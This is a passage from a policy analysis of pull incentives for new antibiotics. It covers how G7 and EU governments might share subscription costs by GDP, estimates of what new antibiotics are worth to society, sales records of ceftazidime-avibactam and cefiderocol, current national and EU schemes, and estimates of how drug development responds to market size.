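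The United States matters most because it could pay most of the reward. The PASTEUR Act, a bill in the US Congress, would pay $75 million to $300 million a year per drug for ten years, according to the Council of Canadian Academies. The top rate is 71% of Outterson's $420 million. If Congress passed the bill and paid at the top rate, other governments would be tempted to leave the rest to ordinary sales. If the United States paid nothing, the others would have to raise their payments by two-thirds to reach the same total.

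The incentive to free ride is strongest for small countries. A company is unlikely to abandon a drug because Canada withholds 3.7% of the reward, so Canada could keep its money and expect the same drugs to exist. But few new antibiotics reach Canada, where manufacturers face an expensive approval process for a small market. A subscription that requires the company to supply the drug gives Canada access that it cannot get by free riding.

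This argument is good for countries that companies tend to neglect, but weaker for the United States, where most new antibiotics launch first. The US government would mainly be paying for drugs that do not exist yet.

Governments could instead promise to pay only if enough others did. For example, each promise could take effect once countries with 80% of the group's GDP had signed up. No country would then risk paying alone, but the United States and the EU would each have a veto. Until both had joined, investors could not count on any of the money.

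### Why investors discount the promise

Even if every country signed up, investors could not be sure that later governments would keep paying, because about twenty years pass between the start of preclinical work and the last payment. By approval, the company would already have spent the money to develop the drug, so a finance minister looking for savings could cut the payments without losing the drug. Companies would then be less likely to start work on another.

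A small yearly risk of cancellation greatly reduces the value of the promise. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year, starting today, that governments will permanently cancel the $420 million subscription. It then has only a 60% chance of still existing when the drug is approved, and the payments are worth about $1.2 billion on approval day instead of $2.6 billion. To give the company the same incentive, governments would have to promise about $885 million a year. The 5% is only an illustration. The company could still sell its drug after a cancellation, but sales of a typical antibiotic are too low to help much.

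Investors have some reason to doubt the G7's promises. By May 2024, only the UK had followed up on the pledges made at the 2022 meeting, according to the Global Coalition on Aging's *Report Urges G7 Countries to Commit to Incentives for Antibiotic Development*. Italy's parliament has since approved a fund to pay for new antibiotics. Japan's pilot scheme had a 2024 budget of ¥1.2 billion, or about $8 million, while Goh and colleagues put Japan's fair share at $34 million a year for a single drug. The PASTEUR Act had not become law by late 2024, although its supporters had reintroduced it.

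The G7's priorities also change with its presidency, which rotates each year. Health ministers supported incentives for antibiotics under the British, German, Japanese and Italian presidencies of 2021 to 2024, and the drug industry called on Canada to act in 2025. France took over in 2026, and its Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* lists seven groups of ministers for the French presidency, none of them for health. But the G7 development ministers (2026) wrote in April that they might consider advance market commitments and volume guarantees for health products in partner countries.

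As leaders met in Évian in June, about fifty experts urged France in *Le Monde* to act on antibiotic resistance, the BEAM Alliance reports in *The G7 presidency presents a unique opportunity for France*. The summit's three declarations on health and development dealt with international partnerships, an Ebola outbreak and cancer, according to Focus 2030's *G7 2027* (2026).

Governments would find a contract harder to abandon than a declaration. IFPMA wants them to assess a drug while it is still in clinical trials and commit to paying for it if regulators later approve it. The company would then know what it stood to earn before paying for phase 3. A company deciding whether to begin preclinical work would still have to trust that governments would be offering contracts several years later.

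The Canadian panel suggested contracts of three to five years at first, with an option to extend them to ten, and payments that could rise or fall as doctors learned how well the drug worked. This would protect taxpayers from overpaying for a drug that turns out to add little. But if investors count only the first five years of a subscription of $420 million a year, it is worth $1.6 billion at approval, compared with $2.6 billion for all ten years. If they count only the first three, it is worth $1.0 billion. A government that wants the right to cut payments will have to offer more per year to attract the same investment.

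### Objections to using GDP

The most common objection is that GDP has nothing to do with how much a country needs new antibiotics. Resistance varies widely between countries, partly because some use far more broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria. Under the GDP formula, a country that has used its antibiotics carefully pays as much as one with the same GDP that has not.

Brassel and colleagues considered dividing the bill by resistance rates or by each country's share of the antibiotics market, but preferred GDP because it reflects ability to pay. Goh and colleagues add that resistant bacteria cross borders. Timing is probably a better reason not to use current resistance, because a reward promised today pays for drugs that will arrive in ten years or more, when the pattern of resistance may be different. Dividing by need would also give poor countries with many resistant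 infections bills they could not pay. Under a revenue guarantee, need already has some effect on what each country pays, because a country with more resistant infections buys more of the drug and can end up paying more than its share.

Countries also want different drugs. Untreatable infections are still rare in the UK, where some people would rather have safer versions of existing antibiotics than drugs for the bacteria WHO ranks as most dangerous. Brassel and colleagues therefore suggest that countries divide the cost by GDP but let national priorities partly determine which drugs qualify. When England chose drugs for its pilot scheme, it gave 34% of the points for local need and 21% for global need.

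This makes the scheme easier to defend to taxpayers, but the developer can receive less than the intended total. If a drug qualifies in the United States and the UK but not in the EU or Japan, the developer receives only about half. For this reason, IFPMA wants countries to align their rules and suggests starting from WHO's list of priority bacteria.

Dividing the bill by GDP can also leave out what a country has already spent. Goh and colleagues would subtract public funding for clinical trials from a country's payments, so if the United States gave $100 million towards a drug's trials, it would pay $10 million a year less for ten years. But money is worth more to the developer the earlier it arrives. At a 10% annual discount rate, $100 million received three years before approval is worth $133 million on approval day, while ten yearly payments of $10 million are worth $61 million. The United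 States would get credit for less than half of what its money was worth to the company, and no credit for grants to drugs that failed.

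## What a new antibiotic is worth to society

A valuation estimates what a new antibiotic's benefits are worth, which is the most governments should pay for it. Cost models estimate the least a developer would accept, and dividing the bill by GDP sets each country's share, but neither shows whether the drug is worth the money. If a developer needs $2.6 billion and the benefits are worth $10 billion, any payment in between leaves both sides better off. If the benefits are worth only $2 billion, governments should spend the money on something else. A high valuation is a reason to pay a reward, but not to pay more than the developer needs.

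Health economists usually measure benefits in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year of illness counts for less. Some use *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. Economists then multiply the years gained by the amount a health system would pay for each one.

In the 2014 report where it estimated development costs, ERG also estimated the QALYs that a future drug would add for each of several types of infection. It then converted them into a social value, meaning today's value of the benefits to everyone. Because the drugs did not exist, ERG had to assume that patients whom existing drugs had failed would respond to the new one, and that it would shorten illness about as much as existing drugs do. Darrow and Powers point out that ERG conceded these assumptions could be badly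 wrong. The first assumption probably matters more, since a patient who would have recovered on an old drug gains little from a new one.

### The American calculation

In 2022, Adrian Towse, who co-wrote two of the early cost estimates, and Rachel Silverman Bonnifield made a fuller calculation for the Center for Global Development. They estimated what the United States would gain by paying its share of a 30-year subscription programme, and assumed the following.

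- The programme produces 18 drugs, three for each of the six bacteria that cause the most deaths. None of the 18 would exist without it.
- Each drug needs a worldwide subscription of $4.5 billion over ten years, which is Outterson's $4.2 billion adjusted for inflation. The US pays 46%, its share of the combined GDP of the G7 and the EU in 2021, or $2.1 billion per drug.
- The six bacteria kill 27,800 Americans a year. Without new drugs, that number grows by 2% a year.
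- Doctors hold each drug in reserve for four years. It then prevents 5% of the deaths, and this effect shrinks by 2% a year as bacteria become resistant.
- Each death costs 17 DALYs, worth $100,000 apiece, and $131,000 in health care.
- Future costs are worth 3.5% less for each year of delay, but future health only 1.5% less, because people value health more as they grow richer.

The number of deaths that the programme prevents in year t is then

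27,800 × 1.02^t × 5% × N

where N is the number of drugs in use, counting each at its remaining strength. By year 30, N is about 12 and the programme prevents 61% of the deaths. Over the whole period it saves 383,000 lives, out of 1.15 million that the bacteria would otherwise take. Towse and Silverman Bonnifield value the health gain at $471 billion and the savings on health care at $24 billion, or $495 billion together. The US pays $17.9 billion, so each dollar brings back about $28. Over the first ten years the return is only 6 to 1, because the payments start well before most of the benefits.

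Some of these assumptions are cautious. The calculation values a death at $1.7 million, while US agencies usually value preventing one at $10 million to $12 million. It also leaves out lost work and an antibiotic's benefits to people other than the patient.

Other assumptions in the calculation are generous. Regulators approved 18 antibacterial drugs in the 2010s without any such programme, although few were innovative. DRIVE-AB's count implies that four or five innovative ones arrive every 30 years. American deaths from resistant infections fell between 2013 and 2019, according to the government data that the calculation uses. The calculation also assumes that the third drug against a bacterium prevents as many deaths as the first, even though the first would already have cured some of the same patients.

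The table shows how the 30-year return changes with the assumptions. The first four rows are the published results, and the rest come from putting other values into the same formula.

| Assumption | Return over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 28 to 1 |
| The US pays the whole subscription | 13 to 1 |
| Deaths do not grow | 18 to 1 |
| Each drug prevents 2% of deaths at its peak, not 5% | 11 to 1 |
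| Health discounted at 3.5%, like costs | 19 to 1 |
| Five of the 18 drugs would have come anyway | 20 to 1 |
| The last four changes together | 3.6 to 1 |

The return is good even in the last row. With the other assumptions unchanged, each drug needs to prevent only about 0.2% of the deaths at its peak, or some 50 American deaths a year, for the programme to break even. Paying is therefore worthwhile even if the drugs work less well than Towse and Silverman Bonnifield assumed, provided they prevent some deaths that existing drugs would not. The 5% figure is an assumption, and no trial result supports it.

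### Results for other countries

Towse and Silverman Bonnifield repeated the calculation for the other G7 members and the EU, using local figures for deaths, health costs and the value of a DALY. The last column, calculated from their results, shows each country's discounted payments per life saved.

| Country | Payment per drug | Value of a DALY | Lives saved in 30 years | Return | Cost per life saved |
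|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | $178m | $38,600 | 48,100 | 20 to 1 | $32,000 |
| European Union | $1,532m | $50,300 | 384,900 | 18 to 1 | $35,000 |
| Japan | $443m | $38,200 | 269,700 | 28 to 1 | $14,000 |
| United Kingdom | $286m | $24,800 | 88,400 | 11 to 1 | $28,000 |
| United States | $2,061m | $100,000 | 383,000 | 28 to 1 | $47,000 |

The UK pays much less than the US for each life saved, yet it has the lowest return because British health authorities put a lower value on a year of healthy life (a DALY). If they used the American figure of $100,000, the return would be 44 to 1. The ratios therefore can't show which country needs the drugs most. Inserm, which got the same results for the EU, lists the value of a DALY among the three assumptions that matter most, along with the growth of resistance and the drugs' peak effect.

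For the whole world, the return rises to 125 to 1 and the programme saves 9.9 million lives, about 1.2 million of them in the countries in the table. These figures assume that the drugs reach patients everywhere. Companies have been slow to sell new antibiotics even in Canada, so poor countries would probably need a separate arrangement to get them.

### How England valued two antibiotics

England's health service, the NHS, needed to value real drugs when it began its subscription pilot. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) normally judges whether a treatment is worth its cost to the NHS by looking at the cost and benefit for an average patient. For the pilot, it estimated each drug's benefit to the whole population over 20 years, leaving out the drug's price, so that NHS England could negotiate a fixed yearly payment.

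NICE's *Committee discussion* of cefiderocol describes how a university team modelled the drug's benefits and a committee then adjusted the result.

1. The team estimated the QALYs that each patient would gain in the uses where cefiderocol should help most, such as pneumonia caused by bacteria that can destroy the main last-line antibiotics.
2. It multiplied these by the number of patients expected over 20 years, which gave about 5,400 QALYs.
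3. The committee doubled the total because the drug would also help patients outside the model, such as people with weak immune systems.
4. It added another 50% for benefits that the model had missed, bringing the total to 16,200 QALYs.
5. It assigned at least 60% of the total to a ten-year contract, since other kinds of drug deliver about that share of their benefits in their first ten years. This came to at least 970 QALYs a year.

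NICE assumes that the NHS can gain one QALY by spending £20,000 on other care, so 970 QALYs are worth £19.4 million a year. For the other drug in the pilot, NICE's *Ceftazidime–avibactam for treating severe drug-resistant gram-negative bacterial infections* (2022) gives at least 530 QALYs a year, or £10.6 million. Both values exceed the pilot's payment cap of £10 million a year. Without the adjustments in steps 3 and 4, cefiderocol would have been worth £6.5 million, so its value exceeded the cap because of the committee's judgment.

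The UK's fair share of a $4.2 billion subscription is about £23 million a year per drug if only the G7 pays, which is more than either drug is worth. Assigning all 20 years of benefits to the contract would raise cefiderocol's value to about £32 million, but ceftazidime–avibactam's to only about £18 million. On these figures, the UK would be right to pay its full share for some antibiotics and less for others.

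#### Benefits beyond the treated patient

Economists group the wider benefits of an antibiotic under five headings, often shortened to STEDI. The committee considered each of them for cefiderocol.

| Benefit | How it arises | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | A drug that kills few kinds of bacteria replaces one that kills many, which slows resistance | None, because cefiderocol itself kills many kinds |
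| Transmission | Curing one patient stops the infection from spreading | Unlikely, and the effect could go either way |
| Enablement | Surgery, chemotherapy and transplants can go ahead safely | Real, and only partly in the model |
| Diversity | Having more drugs reduces the use of each one | Real, and not in the model |
| Insurance | The drug is ready if resistance suddenly gets worse | Real, and only partly in the model |

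The team did try to model insurance. On the suggestion of one committee member with expertise in infectious disease, it assumed a 1% chance that a highly resistant bacterium would emerge in ten years' time, infect 25 people in its first year and then spread by 20% a year. The committee thought the NHS should pay more than the average expected benefit to guard against a disaster, but had no basis for deciding how much more. The extra 50%, which the committee did not calculate from data, covers this and everything else left out of the model.

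#### How uncertain the results were

Woods, Kearns and Schmitt (2025) helped carry out the two valuations. Their review, *Assessing the Value of New Antimicrobials*, describes "profound uncertainty" in the estimates. The clinical trials had mostly enrolled patients whose infections older drugs could still treat. The team therefore relied on laboratory tests of which drugs stop which bacteria, and asked five to seven experts how those results would affect patients. The number of patients who needed the drugs was also unknown. For cefiderocol, one way of classifying laboratory samples gave 600 people a year, and another gave 1,300.

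The benefits were also modest, according to Woods and colleagues, because few infections resist every existing drug and the patients who have them tend not to live long even if cured. The committee's total for cefiderocol averages 810 QALYs a year. In the calculation for the G7, by contrast, each new drug prevents 5% of the UK's 6,400 yearly deaths from the six bacteria, a gain of about 5,500 DALYs a year. If cefiderocol is typical, the UK's return is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 rather than 11 to 1, allowing for England's smaller population, the years in reserve and different ways of discounting. The programme would still be worthwhile for the UK, but with much less room for error.

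### The comparison with the cost of resistance

Supporters of rewards often compare their cost with that of resistance. Evans and colleagues calculate that six new antibiotics at $2.6 billion each would cost about $16 billion, paid over 10 to 20 years. They compare this with the $28.9 billion a year that resistance is expected to cost the health systems of 34 countries until 2050, and another $36.9 billion a year in lost work. The resistance estimates come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, whose *Embracing a One Health Framework to Fight Antimicrobial Resistance* puts the total at about $58 per person a year.

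The comparison is misleading because the drugs would leave most of the $28.9 billion in place. The payments should be compared with the costs the drugs would remove. Spread over 10 to 20 years, $16 billion is $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion a year, so the six drugs would have to cut these health-system costs by roughly 3% to 5% to pay for themselves in that time.

Whether they would depends on the share of deaths each drug prevents, which is uncertain. If each drug prevents 5% of deaths from the six main bacteria, and costs fall in line with deaths, six drugs at full strength would save about $6 billion a year. At 2% they would save $2.5 billion, and if they work no better than existing drugs they would save nothing. Costs may also fall by less than deaths. Darrow and Powers cite a New York study in which treating a patient infected with MRSA, a common resistant bacterium, cost $34,000, compared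 with $31,500 for the ordinary form. A drug that completely overcame the resistance would have cut the cost of treating an MRSA patient by about 7%.

Governments can also reduce the harm from resistance without new drugs. The OECD's *Cost-effectiveness of interventions relevant to tackling antimicrobial resistance* models programmes such as antibiotic stewardship and better hand hygiene in hospitals, and finds that they reduce deaths. A fair test of a reward is to compare it with spending the same money on these measures.

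### Whether new antibiotics help patients

Several critics doubt that the drugs would improve health at all. Sinha, Powers and Kesselheim (2021), in *The Wrong Cure*, argue that the evidence behind many approvals does not show whether the new antibiotic is better than older ones. Since companies usually win approval with non-inferiority trials, a government that pays for approval alone could spend billions on a drug that cures no more patients than the old one.

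Darrow and Powers cite a review of antibiotics approved in the US between 2010 and 2015, none of which had improved survival or disability in its main trials. Three trials of later drugs did show superiority, but only because of urine test results, not because patients fared better. The GAIN Act of 2012, an earlier American incentive, also did not require better outcomes. It gave qualifying antibiotics five more years of protection from generic competition, and none of them has been shown to improve outcomes.

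Cefiderocol is their most awkward example. In one trial against the best available treatment, more patients died in the cefiderocol group. Of the three randomised trials that the English team found, only this one enrolled patients with infections resistant to last-line drugs. The trial included no tests of statistical significance and very few patients with the kind of resistance that the team was modelling, so it doesn't show that the drug is harmful. But it also doesn't support the estimate of 970 QALYs a year, which rests on laboratory results.

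Darrow and Powers also calculate what a $3 billion reward would cost per death prevented if the drug prevented every death from its target forever. The cost would be about $28,000 for MRSA, which kills 10,600 Americans a year. It would be $4.8 million for drug-resistant tuberculosis, which kills 62, and $60 million for drug-resistant *Shigella*, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Real drugs would prevent fewer deaths, so each death prevented would cost more. The calculation is a strong argument against paying the same reward for every target, but a weak one against rewards in general, because the costs for the most common bacteria are far below the $10 million to $12 million that US agencies will pay to prevent a death.

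### The reply to the critics

In their paper for the Center for Global Development, Towse and Silverman Bonnifield argue that non-inferiority trials are usually the only ethical choice. Doctors can't give half the patients in a trial a drug that they expect to fail, so companies test new antibiotics on infections that the old drug still cures, where even an excellent new drug will look no better. Laboratory and dosing studies then have to show that the new drug also works against resistant bacteria. Trials in patients with highly resistant infections fill slowly because such patients are rare, and Towse and Silverman Bonnifield think society should want them to be rare when a new drug arrives.

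This explains why proof is missing, but proof still matters because drugs that look promising in the laboratory sometimes fail in very sick people. The cefiderocol trial also shows that companies can study resistant infections directly. The reply is more convincing for drugs kept in reserve, because their main benefit would come if resistance spread, and no trial can measure that today. The size of that benefit depends on how fast resistance grows. Resistance in American veterans' hospitals fell or held steady between 2011 and 2020, which is some evidence for the critics' view.

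### Paying more for proven benefit

Both sides accept that better drugs should earn more. Sinha and colleagues want incentives to follow clinical benefit and patient outcomes. An article published by GARDP (2023), a non-profit that develops antibiotics, proposes that American subscriptions should ideally require a trial showing that the drug beats the alternatives against resistant infections. If such a trial is impossible, the developer should at least show in clinical studies that the drug works against a priority bacterium or meets an unmet need.

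Brassel and colleagues propose paying a minimum fee for every eligible drug, equal to the country's fair share, and more for drugs of higher value. Because the English valuations took so much time and money, they suggest scoring drugs on a points system for the first few years and moving to full QALY estimates later. Health authorities would reassess each drug once they had data from ordinary use. The minimum fee protects developers, but the critics object to paying the full share for a drug with no proven advantage.

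Linking more of the payment to proof would meet that objection, but the top rate would have to be higher to make up for the added risk. Suppose a drug earns the top rate if it proves better than existing treatments and a quarter of that rate if it does not, and a developer thinks the two outcomes equally likely. The developer would need a top rate of $672 million a year to expect $420 million. Governments would spend the same on average as with a flat $420 million, but four-fifths of the money would go to drugs that had proved better.

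## What antibiotics have earned and how developers respond to larger markets

Cost models and valuations depend on forecasts. Sales records show what antibiotics have earned, and economists have measured how many more drugs companies develop when the market for a kind of drug grows. Both kinds of evidence help to test the models, though neither directly gives the size of a reward.

### Ten years of sales

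Goh and colleagues chose ceftazidime-avibactam and cefiderocol because both had qualified for England's subscription pilot. They compared the two drugs' sales in the G7 and EU countries with the yearly income that a developer needs for ten years, according to Outterson's model. The sales figures came from IQVIA, a company that collects data from manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies.

In 2024 dollars, the low, middle and high targets are $258 million, $363 million and $562 million. Goh and colleagues adjusted the targets to prices in each drug's launch year, so the middle target is $283 million for ceftazidime-avibactam and $316 million for cefiderocol.

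| Year | Ceftazidime-avibactam | Cefiderocol |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $20m | – |
| 2016 | $31m | – |
| 2017 | $63m | – |
| 2018 | $126m | – |
| 2019 | $169m | – |
| 2020 | $169m | $9m |
| 2021 | $315m | $71m |
| 2022 | $299m | $137m |
| 2023 | $329m | $184m |
| 2024 | $336m | $219m |
| Total | $1,857m | $620m |
| Middle target for the same years | $2,826m | $1,578m |

Ceftazidime-avibactam's annual sales passed its middle target of $283 million in the seventh year and have stayed above it, but its total sales over ten years were only two-thirds of the target. The shortfall was larger in present value because the sales came late. Discounted at 10%, they were worth about $0.95 billion on approval day, or 55% of the value of steady sales at the target. Cefiderocol earned 39% of its target in five years, though its sales have risen every year.

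Goh and colleagues report that ceftazidime-avibactam's total revenue just passed the low target in its tenth year. This seems to depend on their chart showing revenue in 2024 dollars but targets in launch-year dollars. Without adjusting for inflation, the drug earned $1.86 billion, below the low target of about $2.0 billion.

The middle target also applies to a company that buys a drug ready for phase 2. In Outterson's model, an antibiotic must earn about $383 million a year in 2015 prices to repay the cost of all the work from the laboratory onwards, and ceftazidime-avibactam has never earned that much in a year.

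### Which countries paid their share

Goh and colleagues divided each target among countries according to GDP and calculated what each country would have added under a revenue guarantee starting at the drug's launch. The table gives the totals of their yearly figures.

| Payer | Ceftazidime-avibactam, 2015–2024 | Cefiderocol, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $244m | $288m |
| European Union | $468m | $416m |
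| Japan | $260m | $144m |
| United Kingdom | $102m | $38m |
| Canada | $100m | $60m |
| Total | $1,174m | $946m |

Only Italy's purchases met the middle target in total for both drugs, probably because resistant infections are more common there and doctors use more of both drugs. The United States met it for ceftazidime-avibactam. Canada and Japan would have owed almost their whole share every year, since the drugs earned almost nothing there. Even cefiderocol, which the Japanese company Shionogi developed, earned almost nothing in Japan. The paper's summary says that no G7 country meets the high targets, although Italy is an exception in its results.

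A guarantee for ceftazidime-avibactam would have cost governments about $1.2 billion, less than half of the $2.8 billion target. They would have paid most of it in the first six years, when small companies tend to run out of money. The cost would have been this low only because the drug sold well. An antibiotic with the median sales of $16 million a year would need a top-up of about 95% of the 2024 target.

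#### What the figures can show

These are only two drugs, and they are the two best sellers. Their sales show that a recent antibiotic can approach the middle target after several years on the market, but not how likely the next one is to do so. A developer deciding whether to start work also has to account for the drugs that sell $16 million.

IQVIA's prices are before rebates, so the developers received less than the table shows. The early figures by country are even rougher because, for the period before January 2018, Goh and colleagues had only worldwide revenue for ceftazidime-avibactam, which they split in proportion to each country's treatment days. This assumes the same price everywhere. If the American price was higher, as it usually is, they understated US sales in those years and overstated the top-ups the US would have owed.

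The result for the United Kingdom is the least secure. Goh and colleagues found that the UK met its target for ceftazidime-avibactam from 2022 and for cefiderocol from 2023. IQVIA does not record subscription payments, so they assumed that England paid the pilot's maximum of £10 million a year for each drug. The assumption is reasonable because NICE valued both drugs above the cap. But £10 million was about $12 million, and the UK's targets were $17 million and $19 million. The UK could have met them only if Goh and colleagues added ordinary sales to the fee, which is meant to replace those sales.

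For 2024, Goh and colleagues assumed a larger payment of £23.7 million, the maximum under the expanded scheme, but contracts under that scheme have not started. On the pilot's payments alone, the UK was contributing roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its share, still far more than Japan or Canada. Goh and colleagues are right that the UK was the only country making substantial payments unrelated to sales.

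### What governments pay in late 2026

The UK's scheme is the most advanced, but it has moved slowly. The health service announced it in 2019 and began paying for two drugs in July 2022. The tender for the expanded version opened in August 2024, with a budget of £100 million a year and contracts of £5 million to £20 million per drug in England (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*, 2024). The larger sum of £23.7 million is for the whole UK. A panel scores each drug on its effectiveness, pharmacology and benefit to the health system, and the score determines the payment. The government's progress report of 4 December 2026 puts the start of the contracts in 2027 (Marshall, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*, 2026).

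The budget would cover five drugs at the top rate. Only drugs in the upper bands will earn the UK's full fair share of the middle target, which is about £17.5 million a year. NHS England (2020) acknowledged at the outset that the payments would work as a pull incentive only if other countries offered something similar.

Italy has gone furthest in following it. AMR.Solutions put the budget of Italy's new antibiotics fund at €100 million a year, enough for about five drugs at the country's fair share of $19 million each. But the fund reimburses purchases, so a company still earns more when doctors prescribe more.

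Sweden guarantees companies a minimum income for selected antibiotics to keep the drugs available in its hospitals. It caps the top-up at 4 million kronor (about €358,000) per drug, roughly a tenth of what Sweden would owe if contributions were set by GDP. Japan's pilot had made no publicly announced payment by the end of 2024. Germany and France have changed their rules so that some new antibiotics can earn higher prices, but Goh and colleagues found that large gaps remained in both countries.

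#### The European voucher

The European Union adopted new medicines legislation on 25 November 2026. It takes effect on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The legislation contains two pull incentives for antibiotics, one of which is a voluntary subscription that member states can join together. The German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) reports that a German antibiotic network has called on the German government to join, and notes that the effect of both incentives will depend largely on their design, funding and scope.

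The other is a transferable exclusivity voucher. A company that wins approval for a priority antibiotic receives a voucher for one extra year of protection from generic competition, which it can use on any of its medicines or sell to another company. The Council of the EU (2025) insisted on a limit, so the voucher can't be used on a product with annual sales above €490 million in the preceding four years. The voucher lasts five years, can be transferred only once, and must be used on a product in the fifth or sixth year of its data protection, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide *Getting ready for the EU pharma package*.

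The limit makes the voucher a modest reward. Suppose a medicine sells €490 million in the extra year and would otherwise have lost half its sales to cheap copies. The voucher then brings its user €245 million, some years later, and a buyer will pay less than that for it. By comparison, the EU's fair share of the middle target is $147 million a year for ten years, worth about $900 million on approval day. Some vouchers will be worth more, since a medicine's sales can grow past the limit after the four years. Health services pay for the voucher through the higher price of an unrelated medicine, and the part of that money the buyer keeps does nothing for antibiotics.

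The voucher should at least give the public evidence of what a European reward is worth to a developer. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the parties should disclose the value of each sale.

#### The United States

The PASTEUR Act would pay up to $300 million a year for a single drug, more than all of these schemes together, but Congress was still hearing the case for such payments in 2026, when Outterson testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes another bipartisan bill, the Stop Superbugs Act, which would authorise the National Institutes of Health to facilitate clinical trials of new antibiotics. This would lower the cost of development but would not change the market.

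### Signs of a response from companies

It is too early to see new drugs that companies started developing because of these schemes. On the WHO model's timings, a project that started when England made its first payments in July 2022 would not have finished preclinical work until 2026. The number of products in human trials fell between WHO's last two counts, but those products result from decisions made before 2022. A response would appear first among preclinical projects, where the records are poor.

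CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market* reports that Merck has stopped making and selling Recarbrio, a combination of imipenem and two other compounds, in the United States. US regulators approved the drug in 2019 and extended its use to children in 2025. Merck attributed the withdrawal to a review of its portfolio and said it was not related to safety or quality.

Experts disagreed about what this meant. Henry Skinner, who runs the AMR Action Fund, saw a market failure caused by stewardship. He also noted that Merck had completed the long and costly studies in children that regulators require, while small and medium-sized companies have completed only 10% of theirs. Brad Spellberg, the chief medical officer of a Los Angeles hospital, said that "this drug was never going to be used" and that it had never offered anything that several others did not.

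Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University said Recarbrio's withdrawal left only a narrow gap, because three other drugs work against the main type of resistance it was designed for, although he expected doctors would still want it for some *Pseudomonas* infections. A subscription that paid by medical value might have paid only its lowest rate for Recarbrio. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that an approved antibiotic can earn less than it costs to sell, but weaker evidence that a reward should have kept Recarbrio on the market.

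### Measuring the response to market size

The *innovation elasticity* is the percentage change in the number of new drugs for each 1% change in expected revenue. If expected revenue rises by 10% and companies develop 5% more drugs, the elasticity is 0.5. Economists have estimated the elasticity for medicines in general, because there are too few new antibiotics to estimate it for antibiotics alone.

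Estimates of how strongly developers respond to larger markets vary widely. In a 2004 paper, Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used shifts in the age of the US population to measure changes in demand and found an elasticity of about 4. In 2015 Pierre Dubois and colleagues estimated 0.23 from more recent global data. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the effects of bills, found 0.45 with its own model. Adams (2021) compares the three estimates in *CBO's Simulation Model of New Drug Development* and says it is unclear why the first two differ so much.

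If every new drug cost the same to develop, and companies kept entering until the last one only broke even, a market twice as large would support twice as many drugs, and the elasticity would be 1. An elasticity below 1 means that extra drugs are harder to find or costlier to develop than the existing ones. An elasticity of 4 means that the number of drugs grows much faster than revenue, so the average drug earns less as the market grows. That could happen for a while in a growing field with many unused ideas, but not across a large change in revenue.

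#### The CBO's model

Adams simulated a company's decision before each of the three phases of human trials, assuming it could stop after any phase. The revenue figures, after rebates, came from confidential Medicare records for 2010 to 2018, and the cost figures came from a survey of manufacturers.

He then cut expected returns by 15% to 25% for the best-paid fifth of drugs, which lowered returns across all drugs by an average of 18%. In the first decade, companies launched only 0.5% fewer drugs, because they had already made most of the decisions. The reduction grew to 5% in the second decade and 8% in the third, when about 40 drugs a year reached the market instead of 44. Dividing 8% by 18% gives the elasticity of 0.45.

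The delay would apply to an increase in revenue too. When Medicare, the US health programme for older people, began to cover prescription drugs, the number of phase 1 trials rose by 27% immediately and by 50% in the long run, according to a 2013 study that Adams cites. A 2020 study found that companies first developed more of the least novel drugs and took many years to bring more of the most novel ones into trials. A reward open to any new antibiotic might attract close relatives of existing drugs first, which is a good reason to restrict the reward to innovative antibiotics.

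Two features limit how well the model applies to antibiotics. It holds the number of preclinical projects fixed, although a reward is meant to persuade companies to start more of them. The simulated policy also cuts the income of the most profitable drugs, while a reward would raise the income of some of the least profitable.

In dollar terms, Adams finds that one drug is lost for every $3.5 billion fall in expected returns, and Dubois and colleagues' estimate implies one additional drug for every $2.5 billion increase in market size. Both figures are near or above the upper end of the estimates from the later antibiotic models, but they are averages for all medicines.

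### From $46 million to $363 million a year

Suppose governments raised the average yearly revenue of a new antibiotic from $46 million to the middle target of $363 million, which is 7.9 times as much. If the elasticity stayed constant over the whole increase, the number of new drugs would change by

N₁ / N₀ = (R₁ / R₀)^ε

where N is the number of drugs, R the yearly revenue per drug and ε the elasticity. The last column gives what governments would spend over ten years for each drug that would not otherwise exist. It counts a top-up of $317 million a year for every drug, including the ones that would have come anyway.

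| Elasticity | Estimate | Number of new drugs multiplied by | Spending per extra drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | Dubois and colleagues | 1.6 | $8.4bn |
| 0.45 | CBO | 2.5 | $5.2bn |
| 4 | Acemoglu and Linn | 3,900 | – |

The last row implies thousands of times as many drugs, which no field could produce. An elasticity of 4 therefore cannot hold over a change this large, even if it holds for a small one.

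The other two rows are plausible, and they make a reward look expensive. They would also lower the valuations, because Towse and Silverman Bonnifield assumed that none of their 18 drugs would exist without the programme. If only the share implied by these elasticities were due to the programme, the American return would fall from 28 to 1 to about 17 to 1 at an elasticity of 0.45 and 11 to 1 at 0.23.

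DRIVE-AB's simulation was much more optimistic. In it, a $1 billion reward, smaller than the one in the illustration, multiplied the number of innovative antibiotics by 3.4 to 4.5. Added to sales of $46 million a year, that reward multiplies the approval-day value of a drug's income by about 3.7. Under the two lower elasticities, this would multiply the number of drugs by 1.4 to 1.8. To match DRIVE-AB's result, the elasticity would have to be about 0.9 to 1.1, at least twice the CBO's.

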